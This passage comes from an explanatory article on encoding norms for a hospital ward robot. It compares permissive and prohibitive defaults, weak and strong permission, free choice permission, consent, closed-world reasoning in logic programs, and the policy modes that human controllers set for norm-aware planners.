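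For a robot with a prohibitive default, however, the choice between a blocking rule and a deriving rule can determine whether it may enter. Suppose the programmer writes R3 as a blocking rule. It removes R1's prohibition but does not derive a permission to enter. If the default counts everything without a derived permission as forbidden, the robot still may not enter, even though R3 was meant to allow it. The programmer can avoid this by using a deriving rule, or by making the software count a successful block as a permission. Under a permissive default, both versions of R3 let the robot in.

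None of this takes much computing time. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to work out everything a set of rules makes obligatory or permitted grows linearly with the size of the set. The result is for rules without variables, so a norm about "any room" first has to be rewritten as one rule for each room. This makes the set longer but still manageable for a hospital.

### When two norms clash and neither has priority

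A harder case is the conflict between R1 and R2 over a routine dose for a sleeping patient, assuming that delivering it means entering the room. If no ranking of norms, whether by time, specificity or anything else, decides between them, a cautious program derives neither obligation. Weak permission is the failure to derive the opposite obligation, so entering and staying out both seem to be weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues accept this result for a park where one rule bans vehicles and another requires them to enter in an emergency.

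Many standard reasoning procedures do not deliver it, however. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, proved that when two obligations clash in this way, neither weak permission follows under several of the most widely used procedures in logic programming and formal argumentation. In argumentation, the program builds arguments from facts and norms and works out which of them survive attack. The two main procedures fail on the ward's case for different reasons:

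- The "grounded" procedure accepts an argument only if it can defend it against every attack. The two obligations attack each other, so it accepts neither. The obligation to stay out also attacks the weak permission to enter, and no accepted argument defends that permission, so the procedure doesn't accept it either.
- The "sceptical stable" procedure considers each consistent way of taking sides and keeps what they have in common. If R2 wins, entering is weakly permitted. If R1 wins, staying out is. The two outcomes share neither permission.

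The program thus derives neither a prohibition on entering nor a weak permission to enter. A builder who implements the permissive default in such a system may expect every action to be either forbidden or allowed, but clashes produce actions that are neither.

In *Deontic Argumentation* (November 2025), Governatori and Rotolo proposed a procedure that does produce the weak permissions. It distinguishes ordinary arguments, built on facts and rules, from "imaginary" ones, built on the assumption that each action is weakly permitted. In the ward example, it rejects both obligations in the first round, because each faces an opposing argument whose premises hold. In the second round it accepts both weak permissions, because the only arguments against them have been rejected. Governatori and Rotolo prove that the procedure always gives a single result, never accepts two arguments that attack each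 other, and accepts everything that the grounded procedure does.

Other obligations can depend on whether the weak permissions follow. Both argumentation papers use the example of the *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. The ban clashed with maritime law, which obliges a ship to help a vessel in distress nearby. Under the same law, a ship that is permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. The ship therefore breaks the law by staying to help if the clash gives it a weak permission not to help, but it may stay if nothing follows from the clash. (An Italian court later held that maritime law prevailed, although legal scholars disagreed.) A ward could have a similar norm, under which a robot that may stay out of a room must leave the dose at the nurses' station. The programmer's choice of reasoning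 procedure would then determine whether a routine dose goes to the station.

Governatori and Mullins prefer to treat both actions as permitted, at least for law. They reject treating neither as permitted, because then a person would act illegally whatever they did. They also reject leaving a gap, because a judge has to decide the case. The second reason is weaker for a robot, which can often wait and ask a nurse. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) argue that the cautious starting point itself throws out workable obligations too early. Their system accepts an obligation if it holds under at least one consistent way of applying the norms. Entering and staying out would then each be obligatory under one of these ways, and the robot would still need some means of choosing between them.

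The 2025 procedure seems the best of these for working out which further norms apply, because it always gives an answer. But it is a poor basis for entering a sleeping patient's room, because it gives that action the same status as moving a chair, even though somebody forbade entering the room and nobody considered the chair. A robot with a permissive default should therefore record that the permission came from a conflict. Under a prohibitive default, the robot stays out anyway, because it needs more than a weak permission to act. This in effect decides every such clash in favour of R1, a choice the builder may not have noticed making.

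### "You may use the lift or the stairs"

If a nurse tells a stair-climbing robot "you may use the lift or the stairs", the robot seems to have permission for each. Von Wright observed the same about "you may work or relax", which normally lets the person addressed choose. Logicians call this free choice permission and write it as P(*p* or *q*) → (P*p* and P*q*).

The inference looks harmless but is dangerous in combination with another one. In textbook deontic logic, if an action is permitted, so is anything that logically follows from it. Together the two inferences let the robot reason from R4 as follows:

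1. The robot may use the lift.
2. If it uses the lift, then it uses the lift or records a conversation. So it may use the lift or record a conversation.
3. By free choice, it may record a conversation.

The same argument works for any action in place of recording, so one permission permits everything. The second step is odd even by itself, a puzzle known as Ross's paradox. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives the example that if a child may eat an apple, it follows that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol.

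Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, block the explosion by giving up the second step. They also restrict free choice, because it can fail even without the explosion. At a dinner, etiquette permits a guest to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Unrestricted free choice would permit talking outright, which contradicts the prohibition as soon as the guest takes a bite. Their version has two rules for strong permission:

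- If *p* or *q* is permitted and *p* is forbidden, then *q* is permitted.
- If *p* or *q* is permitted and neither is forbidden, then each is permitted.

When a fire alarm puts the lift off limits, the first rule leaves the robot with the stairs. At other times, the second rule gives it both options. The second rule is sensible for instructions from nurses, but it relies on the norm base to list what is forbidden. If nobody has entered the ban on lifts during a fire alarm, the robot will conclude that it may use the lift. Another problem, which Governatori and Rotolo leave aside, is that permission to take an apple or a pear does not usually mean permission to take both.

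Some logicians, including Shi, use "strong permission" for a different idea related to free choice, in which an action is strongly permitted only if every way of doing it is permitted. R3 does not give the robot a strong permission in this sense, because it does not let the robot enter with its warning lights flashing. Shi also shows that permissions about outcomes can be ambiguous when other agents are involved. In the paper's example, a factory may dump any amount of a pollutant in a river as long as the fish survive. The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day, and a second factory upstream may dump up to 60. The permission could cover only amounts that guarantee the fish survive (up to 40 grams) or any amount that leaves survival possible (up to 100 grams). "You may take any route that doesn't wake the patients" is ambiguous in the same way, since a visitor may be making noise in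 the same corridor.

### Consent

The permissions discussed so far come from people who write rules for the ward. A patient can also give one on the spot by saying "come in". Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, argue that robots need to handle such consent, which can turn a theft into a gift or a trespass into a visit. They take their categories from the law on intentional wrongs against people and property. The ward examples in the table apply those categories to the robot.

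| Kind of consent | What it requires | Ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing, as her words or conduct may show | A patient calls "come in" |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but there is good reason to believe she is | A patient pushes her tray away, and the robot takes it before she has finished |
| Presumed | The person has not consented, but would if asked | A patient has fallen and cannot answer, and the robot goes in |
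| Constructive | A reasonable person would consent, even if this one objects | The robot holds a visitor back while a resuscitation team passes |

Only actual consent works like an explicit permission from the person herself. With apparent consent, the robot is mistaken about her wishes, though the mistake may excuse it. Presumed consent depends on what people would accept, and constructive consent on what they should accept. Sarathy and colleagues call constructive consent controversial because it disregards actual objections. A hospital would do better to write norms for emergencies than to let the robot infer constructive consent.

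Consent also has limits that R3 and R4 lack. A person can attach conditions to it or withdraw it at any time. It does not count if it is forced or if the person lacks the capacity to give it. Under the law, children, intoxicated people and people with certain mental disorders usually lack that capacity. This often matters on a ward, where a patient who says "come in" may be sedated or confused.

Sarathy and colleagues suggest programming consent as rules whose condition is a cue and whose conclusion is a behaviour. Cues can grant, deny, withhold or revoke consent, or make it conditional. A patient who says in the evening "wake me when my tablets come" gives a conditional permission, which makes an exception to R1 for that patient and those tablets. It seems right to let her make this exception, because R1 presumably exists to protect her sleep. She could not permit the robot to record the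 patient in the next bed, because that patient's privacy is not hers to waive.

Silence is weak evidence of consent. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing as the driver takes a route that reminds her of a past trauma. The driver might have a legal defence, but should still notice her distress and offer another route. A patient who doesn't object to the robot's microphone may simply not know that it is on.

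Asking first would settle many of these cases, but it does not suit all of them. In another example from the paper, a cleaner clears a hospital patient's room after visitors have left. The cleaner can throw away the empty food containers without asking, but should leave the greeting cards beside them, and even asking whether to throw the cards away might be inappropriate.

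## Encoding the default with a closed-world assumption

When no norm or consent covers an action, the robot's software still has to classify it as allowed or forbidden. A programmer can set this default with a single line of code that applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to the norms.

Reiter illustrates the assumption with a school database that lists four teachers, three students and who teaches whom. If someone asks who does not teach student B, the natural answer is the two teachers with no entry for B. A program using ordinary logic can't name anyone, because no entry states that those two do not teach B. Storing such statements would take eight negative entries beside the four positive ones, and in most domains the imbalance is far greater. Under the closed-world assumption, the program instead adds the negation of every simple statement that it cannot prove. Norms have the same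 imbalance, since the ward has only four and there is no limit to the things they don't forbid.

The closed-world assumption can contradict the database it completes. Suppose a database states only that *a* or *b* has some property. The program cannot prove that either one has it, so it concludes that neither does, which contradicts the database. Under a prohibitive default, a bare either-or permission would cause this problem in a norm base, as the either-or order did in Žarnić's example. Reiter proved that no such contradiction arises in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are rules with positive conditions and at most one positive conclusion. An either-or permission is not a Horn clause, which is another reason to permit each option separately.

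### Failing to prove something and proving it false

The assumption turns "I cannot prove it" into "it is false", and the difference can be dangerous. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, show this with an example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. An agent at a railway crossing has the instruction "cross the rails if no train approaches". A programmer can write it in two ways:

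- cross if at the crossing, not train
- cross if at the crossing, ¬train

The comma means "and". In the first rule, "not" is negation as failure, so "not train" holds whenever the program tries to derive that a train is approaching and fails. In the second, "¬" is explicit negation, so "¬train" holds only if the program contains or derives the statement that no train is approaching. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice for a bus whose driver relies on sensors. Under the first rule, the bus crosses if no signal of a train arrives, even if that is because the sensor is broken. Under the second, it waits for a signal that the track is clear. Eiter and colleagues prefer the second rule for a situation this dangerous.

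Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added explicit negation to logic programs because the older kind could not represent incomplete information directly. A programmer can still apply the closed-world assumption to one property at a time. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes the rule that Gelfond and Lifschitz gave for this:

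- ¬*p* if not *p*

Both defaults are instances of it, with "A is forbidden" as *p* for the permissive default and "A is permitted" as *p* for the prohibitive one. Since an action that is explicitly not forbidden is permitted, and one that is explicitly not permitted is forbidden, each default takes one line:

- Permissive default: permitted(A) if not forbidden(A)
- Prohibitive default: forbidden(A) if not permitted(A)

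Olson and colleagues program both defaults this way and use only one at a time. The condition "not forbidden(A)" is weak permission, which the permissive line turns into a verdict the robot can act on.

### The ward's norms under each default

The ward's four norms, with one rule to link obligation and permission, make a short program:

- R1: forbidden(enter) if asleep, not urgent
- R2: obligatory(deliver) if listed
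- R3: permitted(enter) if asleep, urgent
- R4: permitted(staff lift)
- Link: permitted(A) if obligatory(A)

Here "asleep" refers to the patient in the room, and "urgent" means the robot is bringing urgent medication. R1 includes R3's exception so the two norms do not contradict each other. Without the link, a prohibitive default would forbid the delivery that R2 requires.

| Action and situation | Norms alone | With the permissive line | With the prohibitive line |
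|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, patient asleep, urgent dose | Permitted (R3) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Enter, patient asleep, anything else | Forbidden (R1) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enter, patient awake, urgent dose | No verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Enter, patient awake, anything else | No verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Deliver the listed medication | Permitted (R2 and link) | Permitted | Permitted |
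| Use the staff lift | Permitted (R4) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Move the chair | No verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Record a conversation | No verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

The two defaults produce different verdicts only in the four rows where the norms give none. Each default also makes some norms redundant. Under a permissive default, R4 changes no verdict, and neither does R3 now that R1 includes the exception. Under a prohibitive default, R1 is the redundant norm.

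The program also does not detect the conflict over a routine dose for a sleeping patient. No rule connects delivering the dose with entering the room, so the program permits the delivery and forbids the entry. Under either default, a planner would not detect that it cannot carry out R2 until the robot reached the door.

### What happens with both lines

A programmer might include both lines by accident, for example by merging files from two teams. The actions that R1 to R4 settle keep the same status. For the chair, the two lines are circular, because moving it is permitted if the program can't derive that it is forbidden, and forbidden if the program can't derive that it is permitted.

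In answer set programming, a widely used form of logic programming, such a program can have several solutions. To test a candidate solution, we assume it is correct, use it to settle every "not", and check whether the remaining rules produce exactly that candidate. There are four candidates for the chair:

| Candidate | What the two lines produce | Solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted only | The permissive line applies and the prohibitive one does not: permitted | Yes |
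| Forbidden only | The prohibitive line applies and the permissive one does not: forbidden | Yes |
| Both | Neither line applies: no verdict | No |
| Neither | Both lines apply: permitted and forbidden | No |

So moving the chair is permitted in one solution and forbidden in the other. Each further unregulated action doubles the number of solutions. When the patient is awake, the three unregulated actions, which involve the chair, the recording and the room, produce eight solutions.

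Eiter and colleagues describe two ways to get an answer from several solutions. Under cautious reasoning, a conclusion must hold in all of them, so the robot can't conclude either that moving the chair is permitted or that it is forbidden. Under brave reasoning, a conclusion has to hold in only one, so the robot concludes both. If the robot acts on the first solution the software finds, its behaviour depends on the search order. In Prolog, an older logic programming language, a query about the chair never returns an answer because the program loops through the circular rules forever.

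*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes such circles as a way to generate alternative possible worlds. This is useful for a planner that compares options, but not for a program that has to decide whether an action is allowed.

Either line alone is safe in this respect. With the permissive line, the program can work out everything that is forbidden and then everything that is permitted. With the prohibitive line, it can work in the opposite order. Logicians call a program "stratified" if it can settle each property before it needs that property's negation. Eiter and colleagues report that a stratified program has exactly one solution. For programs without variables, checking whether a solution exists takes linear time if the program is stratified, whereas the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for all cases.

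A designer who wants different defaults for different actions can keep both lines by limiting each to its own class:

- permitted(A) if ordinary(A), not forbidden(A)
- forbidden(A) if sensitive(A), not permitted(A)

Every unregulated action must belong to exactly one of the two classes. An action in both brings back the circularity, and an action in neither gets no verdict.

### Verdicts that a new norm withdraws

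In ordinary deduction, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a program with either default, it can, so logicians call the program's reasoning non-monotonic. Under the permissive line, the ward robot may record conversations, but if the hospital adds "forbidden(record)", the program can no longer derive "permitted(record)". Under the prohibitive line, the program concludes that entering awake patients' rooms is forbidden until the hospital adds a permission to enter them. New facts can also remove conclusions. When a patient falls asleep, adding the fact "asleep" removes the permission to enter that the permissive line had supplied.

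Under a permissive default, a reviewer cannot point to one line that shows the robot may do something, because the permission depends on the absence of a prohibition anywhere in the norm base. Reviewers have the same problem confirming prohibitions under a prohibitive default, where an action is forbidden because no norm permits it.

It also makes saved verdicts risky. Suppose the software stores "permitted(record)" as a fact to avoid rederiving it. According to Eiter and colleagues, adding a derived conclusion to a stratified program as a fact does not change what follows from the program, so tests of the robot's behavior would show no difference. But if the hospital later forbids recording, the norm base will contain both the prohibition and the old permission. The weak permission should have disappeared, but it now conflicts with the ban, just as R4 would conflict with a ban on the lift.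 The designer should store the norms and rederive the verdicts after every update, or at least mark which permissions came from the default. The robot should also check each action just before doing it, since a plan that was permitted when it left the pharmacy may no longer be permitted when it arrives.

### Defaults that nobody wrote

Many robots will have a default even if no line of their code states one. If the programmer lists forbidden actions and the robot goes ahead with any action not on the list, its default is permissive. The default is prohibitive if the list contains allowed actions and the robot goes ahead only with those. The programmer may have chosen one list over the other only because it was shorter. A database column called "allowed" also creates a default, because the value the database fills in for a new action determines whether the robot treats that action as allowed.

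The redundancy in the ward's program makes this more likely. If a programmer deletes R3 and R4 as redundant, the robot behaves as before, but the next programmer finds only a list of prohibitions and their exceptions, with no sign that anyone chose a permissive default. The deletion also makes the default harder to change later, because a prohibitive default would need those permissions.

Logic programs have a built-in version of this behaviour. Under the "complete knowledge assumption", a statement is false if the program has no rule that concludes it (artint.info, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*). If nobody has written a rule about recording, both "forbidden(record)" and "permitted(record)" are false, so the robot's behaviour depends on which one its control software looks up.

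Researchers have used both kinds of check. Olson and colleagues criticise an earlier norm-guided planner, by Kollingbaum and Norman, for leaving its permissive assumption implicit. Their own planner's check is prohibitive, since it carries out a plan only if it can prove that the action is permissible. The permissive version of their rules needs its closing line to counteract this check. Without that line, the planner could not prove that anything was permissible, so it would do nothing.

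*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) uses a policy language that has a name for each check. An action is "strongly compliant" if the program derives that it is permitted, and "weakly compliant" if the program does not derive that it is not permitted. Moving the chair is weakly but not strongly compliant with the ward's norms. With the same norm base, a robot therefore has a prohibitive default if it requires strong compliance and a permissive default if it requires only weak compliance.

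An explicit default can still miss an action. In answer set programming, the variable A normally stands only for things that the program mentions by name. If "record" appears nowhere in the program, neither line applies to recording, and whether the robot may record again depends on the control software's check. The designer should therefore list all of the robot's actions in the program and extend the list whenever a software update adds an action.

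Prolog has a different problem. If the robot queries whether moving the chair is permitted, the permissive line works as intended. But a planner may request all the permitted actions, leaving A open. Prolog then tries to derive "forbidden(A)" for any A. If the patient is asleep and the dose is routine, it succeeds with "enter", so "not forbidden(A)" fails and the default adds nothing. The planner receives only the actions that R4 and the other norms explicitly permit. The same program is therefore permissive when the query names an action but prohibitive when the query requests a list. The system that Arias and colleagues use avoids this problem because it can answer with a condition, such as "anything except entering".

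### Missing facts and missing norms

So far the robot has had data on whether the patient is asleep. Suppose instead that a bed sensor reports when a patient falls asleep, and it has reported nothing. The robot has a routine dose to deliver in the room. R1 covers sleeping patients' rooms, so it may apply here, but it does not fire because the program cannot derive "asleep". Under the permissive line, the program then fails to derive a prohibition and lets the robot in.

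The missing item here is a fact, and the program needs a separate decision about missing facts. It can close them, by treating "asleep" as false if nobody has reported it:

- ¬asleep if not asleep

A robot can also leave the facts open, so that "¬asleep" holds only if something reports that the patient is awake. Inclezan's policy language separates this decision from the decision about unregulated actions. A policy may leave an action unregulated, but a description of the world must specify whether each property holds. That requirement is reasonable for analysing policies on paper, but on a ward somebody has to write code that closes the facts by completing the description when a sensor gives no reading.

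Closing or opening the facts under each of the two defaults gives four combinations. The next table shows their results for the silent sensor and the routine dose. The third column uses the ward's norms as they stand. The fourth adds "permitted(enter) if ¬asleep", a norm that the robot would need for its ordinary rounds under a prohibitive default. The last column also replaces R1 with the stricter "forbidden(enter) if not ¬asleep, not urgent", which forbids entry unless the robot knows that the patient is awake or that the dose is urgent.

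| Missing facts | Default for norms | Original norms | With a permission for awake patients' rooms | With that permission and the stricter R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Permissive | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Open | Permissive | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| Closed | Prohibitive | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| Open | Prohibitive | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

With the original norms, it makes no difference whether the program treats missing facts as false or leaves them unknown. Leaving them unknown does not protect the patient under a permissive default, because R1 forbids nothing without a positive report that the patient is asleep. This may surprise a designer who has kept "unknown" separate from "awake".

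The fourth column shows that a prohibitive default alone doesn't keep the robot out either. If the program closes the facts, it infers that the patient is awake because the sensor reports nothing, and the new permission then lets the robot in. Only the combination of open facts and a prohibitive default keeps it out. In the last column, the default no longer matters because the norms cover the case however the program treats the missing fact. The robot enters if the facts are closed and stays out if they are open.

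Open facts can also make the robot too cautious. Suppose the sensor reports nothing, the dose is urgent, and the robot has the norms in the last column. R3 permits entry if the patient is asleep, and the added norm permits it if the patient is awake. A nurse would reason that the robot may enter in either case. But the program applies a norm only after deriving its conditions, and it can derive neither "asleep" nor "¬asleep", so neither permission applies. A prohibitive default then forbids the robot to enter with the urgent dose. Removing "asleep" from R3 fixes this, because the rule then permits entry with urgent medication whether or not the patient is asleep.

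### Which conditions the robot should know to be false

A designer cannot require the robot to rule out everything that might make an action wrong. A robot that had to prove that no cable lay across the corridor and no visitor was about to step out of a doorway would never leave the pharmacy. The requirement is worth its cost where a mistake could harm or wrong somebody and the robot has some way of finding out. On the ward, that would include at least these conditions:

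- before entering a room on a routine errand, that the patient is asleep;
- before moving a chair, that somebody is sitting in it or leaning on it;
- before recording, that anyone within range has not agreed to it;
- before using a lift, that a fire alarm is active.

In each case, the robot should act only if it has evidence that the condition is false.

Conditions that create an exception need the opposite treatment, because the robot should apply an exception only when it knows the condition is true. R1 contains "not urgent" for this reason. If the pharmacy's system does not show whether a dose is urgent, "not urgent" holds and R1 keeps the robot out of a sleeping patient's room. If the programmer had written "¬urgent" instead, R1 would not fire until someone confirmed that the dose was routine, and a permissive default would let the robot in meanwhile. As a rule of thumb, a programmer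 should use negation as failure in the conditions of a prohibition like R1 and explicit negation in the conditions of a permission like the crossing rule, so that the robot errs on the side of caution when information is missing.

Under this rule of thumb, the robot waits outside if a nurse forgets to mark a dose as urgent. For medication, it would be better to make the pharmacy's form require an answer about urgency, so that the robot never has to rely on the rule.

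Explicit negation also needs a source, and many sensors report only that something has happened. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* has a version of the crossing example that deals with this. The bus driver may conclude that no train is coming from the lack of any sign of one, but only if the driver is wearing glasses. For the ward, the corresponding rule is:

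- ¬asleep if not asleep, sensor working

This applies the closed-world assumption to the fact only while the sensor can report it. The robot must know that the sensor is working, for example from a signal the sensor sends every minute. If the program assumed that the sensor worked unless it reported a fault, the robot would treat a dead sensor as working.

Facts also go out of date. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) considers what an agent should record after a train has passed. Under the paper's crossing rules, the agent crosses if it has evidence that no train is coming, waits if it has evidence of a train, and listens if it has neither. Once the train has passed, the agent should only remove "train", which leaves open whether another is coming. If it recorded "¬train", it would cross at once. Likewise, if a ward robot loses contact with the sensor in a sleeping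 patient's room, it should eventually stop relying on "asleep" without replacing it with "¬asleep". It could then look through the window in the door.

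## Keeping a third status for actions the rules do not settle

A program can keep "unknown" separate from "awake", and it can treat norms the same way. If the designer leaves out both closing lines, the program can classify an action as permitted, forbidden, or not settled by any norm. A setting in the planner, the software that chooses the robot's sequence of actions, then determines how the robot handles unsettled actions.

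### A policy language that leaves gaps open

Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed a language that works this way in 2008, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL). The strong and weak compliance checks described earlier come from it. A policy in AOPL is a norm base made of statements like these:

- permitted(action) if condition
- ¬permitted(action) if condition
- obl(action) if condition, or obl(¬action) for a duty to refrain
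- ¬obl(action) if condition, which releases the agent from a duty

Putting "normally" in front of a statement makes it defeasible, and "prefer(d1, d2)" makes rule d1 override rule d2. A statement without "normally" is strict and overrides any defeasible statement that conflicts with it. The ward's norms could look like this:

- R1: d1: normally ¬permitted(enter) if asleep
- R2: obl(deliver) if listed
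- R3: d3: normally permitted(enter) if asleep, urgent
- prefer(d3, d1)
- R4: permitted(staff lift)

The software translates the policy into an answer set program. For the chair, that program derives neither "permitted" nor "¬permitted", and the language has no default for choosing between them.

Strong compliance (the program derives that the action is permitted) corresponds to strong permission, and weak compliance (it derives no prohibition) to weak permission. Gelfond and Lobo also call an action non-compliant if the program derives that it is not permitted, which corresponds to prohibition. Strong and weak compliance overlap, as von Wright's permissions do, and Inclezan proves that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant. The overlap is awkward for a planner because it puts the staff lift and the recording in the same class. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) use a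 narrower definition for their agents, under which an action is weakly compliant only if the policy does not specify whether it is permitted. Inclezan later called these unregulated actions "underspecified".

A missing preference is a different problem from a gap. If the programmer forgets "prefer(d3, d1)", R1 and R3 conflict over an urgent dose, and the program has one solution in which entering is permitted and another in which it is forbidden. Inclezan calls such an action ambiguous. An underspecified action is neither permitted nor forbidden in any solution. The original test for weak compliance does not distinguish the two, because it allows any action unless it is forbidden in every solution.

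AOPL also does not infer that an obligatory action is permitted. Meyer and Inclezan's software rejects a policy that both requires and explicitly forbids an action, but it does not make this inference either. The designer therefore has to state that obligatory actions are permitted, as in the earlier program for the ward.

### Modes for the planner

Meyer and Inclezan's agent repeatedly interprets what it has observed, chooses an action, attempts it and observes the result. A human controller gives it a goal and a mode that sets how far it may go beyond its explicit permissions.

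The software keeps two flags for each plan. The strong flag becomes false if the plan contains an action that the program cannot show to be permitted ("not permitted"). The weak flag becomes false if the plan contains an action that the program can show to be forbidden ("¬permitted"). Once a flag becomes false, it stays false for the rest of the plan. To include an unregulated action and keep the strong flag true, the planner must add a waiver for that action. A forbidden action needs a second kind of waiver as well. The modes differ in which waivers they allow and in whether the planner must use as few as possible.

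| Mode | Unregulated actions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | Only if no fully permitted plan reaches the goal | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
| Best effort | Only if no fully permitted plan reaches the goal | Only if no other plan reaches the goal |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | Only if no other plan reaches the goal |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

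Paranoid mode acts as a prohibitive default and subordinate mode as a permissive one. Cautious mode has no equivalent among the closing lines, because what it allows depends on which other plans are available. Suppose a chair blocks the shortest corridor and a longer one is clear. The norms permit the robot to drive along both but do not settle whether it may push the chair. In subordinate mode, the robot pushes the chair aside because that is quicker. In cautious and paranoid modes, it takes the longer corridor. If there were no other way, it would push the chair in cautious mode but wait in paranoid mode.

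Cautious mode treats all unregulated actions as equally bad, which is a flaw in what seems a sensible compromise. The planner minimises the number of waivers, so if the robot could complete an errand either by recording one conversation or by moving two chairs, it would record the conversation.

Obligations have their own modes, so a controller can tolerate omissions but not forbidden acts, or the reverse. Obligations need no third class, because an agent has no duty to do something unless someone has made it obligatory.

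### Alice, Bob and the knock

Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes with an agent called Alice, whose goal is to greet Bob. There are four rooms in a row, with Alice in the first and Bob in the fourth. The policy permits Alice to move between rooms and to knock on doors, and it has two statements about greeting:

- permitted(greet) if the person is not busy working
- permitted(greet) if the person is busy working and someone has knocked on the door of the room

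Bob is free at first, so Alice has two fully permitted plans. She can go through the three doors and greet him, which takes four steps, or add a knock at the last door, which takes five. She chooses the shorter plan. When she reaches the third room, she observes that Bob is busy and infers that he has just started work. The last step of her plan is now unregulated, because no statement forbids or permits greeting a busy person without knocking.

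What she does next depends on her mode:

- In utilitarian mode, she continues and greets Bob without knocking.
- In paranoid mode, she abandons the plan and makes a new one that begins with a knock on Bob's door. The knock makes the greeting explicitly permitted again.
- In best-effort mode, she also knocks, because a fully permitted plan exists. If there had been none, she would have greeted Bob anyway.

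By the definitions, a cautious Alice would knock and a subordinate one would not.

The gap appeared even though no norm had changed. Alice's plan was fully permitted when she set out, and she noticed the gap only because the software reassesses her plan after each observation. The example also shows that a robot can sometimes get out of a gap by itself, by doing something permitted that satisfies the condition of a permission. On a ward, asking a nurse could have the same effect, though the answer may not be worth the interruption.

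Paranoid mode works well here because the policy permits everything else Alice needs to do. R1 to R4 permit much less. They don't permit the robot to roll along a corridor, so in paranoid mode it could not leave the pharmacy until someone wrote norms permitting ordinary movement.

In a second version, Bob is Alice's supervisor, and a strict statement forbids greeting a supervisor who is busy, so knocking no longer helps. In paranoid mode, Alice gives up the goal and waits for the situation to change. In best-effort mode, she uses both waivers and greets him. A ward robot in that mode would take a routine dose into a sleeping patient's room if it had no other way to deliver it. That is too much freedom for everyday errands, so only the first three modes in the table look suitable for a ward, except perhaps in an emergency.

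### Finding the gaps before the robot starts work

A planner that prefers permitted actions may never choose an action that the norms omit by mistake. Inclezan gives this as a reason to look for gaps while people are still writing the policy. The proposed check tests, for one action in one state of the world, whether the program can have a solution in which the action is neither permitted nor forbidden. If it can, the software reports to the policy's writer either that no statement mentions the action, or that some statements do but their conditions do not hold.

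On the ward, recording a conversation would get the first explanation. Entering an awake patient's room would get the second, with a note that R1 and R3 do not apply because "asleep" is false. The difference helps a rule writer, who may have forgotten about recordings but probably had a view about awake patients when writing R1.

Inclezan uses a military policy as an example:

1. An officer may not command a mission that he or she authorised.
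2. A colonel may command a mission that he or she authorised.
3. A military observer can never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

The paper uses these statements mainly to show conflicts, such as the one between the first two, but the policy also has a large gap. It forbids observers to authorise missions and never permits anyone to do so, which leaves authorisation unregulated for everyone else. A reader would naturally assume that other officers may authorise missions, but an agent in paranoid mode could not act on that assumption.

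The framework also warns the author when permissions and obligations are mismatched, and ranks the warnings by urgency. The most urgent warning is for an obligation to do something forbidden, followed by an obligation not to do something permitted, and then an obligation to do something unregulated. R2 would trigger the last warning if the designer had not added the link from obligation to permission.

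Inclezan proves properties of the checks but reports no experiments with them. Using them on a real ward would take some work, because each check covers one action in one fully described state. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations to check for each action, although some may be physically impossible. The checks also cannot cover an action that is missing from the description of the robot.

### Changing the mode during a task

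Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let a controller change the mode partway through a plan, for example during a rescue. They use three modes that Harders and Inclezan had defined in 2023:

- Safe mode excludes forbidden actions and looks for the plan with the highest percentage of explicitly permitted ones. Plan length comes second.
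- Normal mode also excludes forbidden actions, but puts plan length first.
- Risky mode ignores the norms and looks for the shortest plan.

None of these is a prohibitive default, because even Safe mode accepts unregulated actions when necessary. Safe mode's use of a percentage is also a weakness. A plan with one unregulated action and one permitted action scores 50%, but adding eight pointless permitted actions raises the score to 90%. Taken literally, the rule would favour a plan in which a ward robot rides up and down in the staff lift before moving a chair. Counting the unregulated actions, as Meyer and Inclezan do, avoids this problem.

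When the mode changes, the software makes a new plan from that step on. It evaluates earlier actions under the mode in force when the robot took them. Glaze and Inclezan tested this on ten scenarios with a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. In their main example, the robot needed 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky. When the controller switched it from Safe to Normal after three actions and to Risky after seven, it needed 10. In another scenario, the silver was in a medium-risk location, which the robot may not enter in Safe mode, so the robot waited indefinitely unless the controller changed the mode.

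Planning was quick enough for tasks of this size. In 14 further scenarios, which involved moving through rooms with locked doors and fires, planning took about 7 to 10 seconds without a mode change and 13 to 16 with one. All six people who tried the mining software's interface gave it the maximum score for ease of changing modes.

The mining results show that a controller can switch modes, but they show little about unregulated actions. Every norm in that domain is a duty to refrain, so the percentage of explicitly permitted actions is zero in every plan. The Safe plan was longer because Safe mode adds a norm against medium-risk locations.

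### Penalties and the default value

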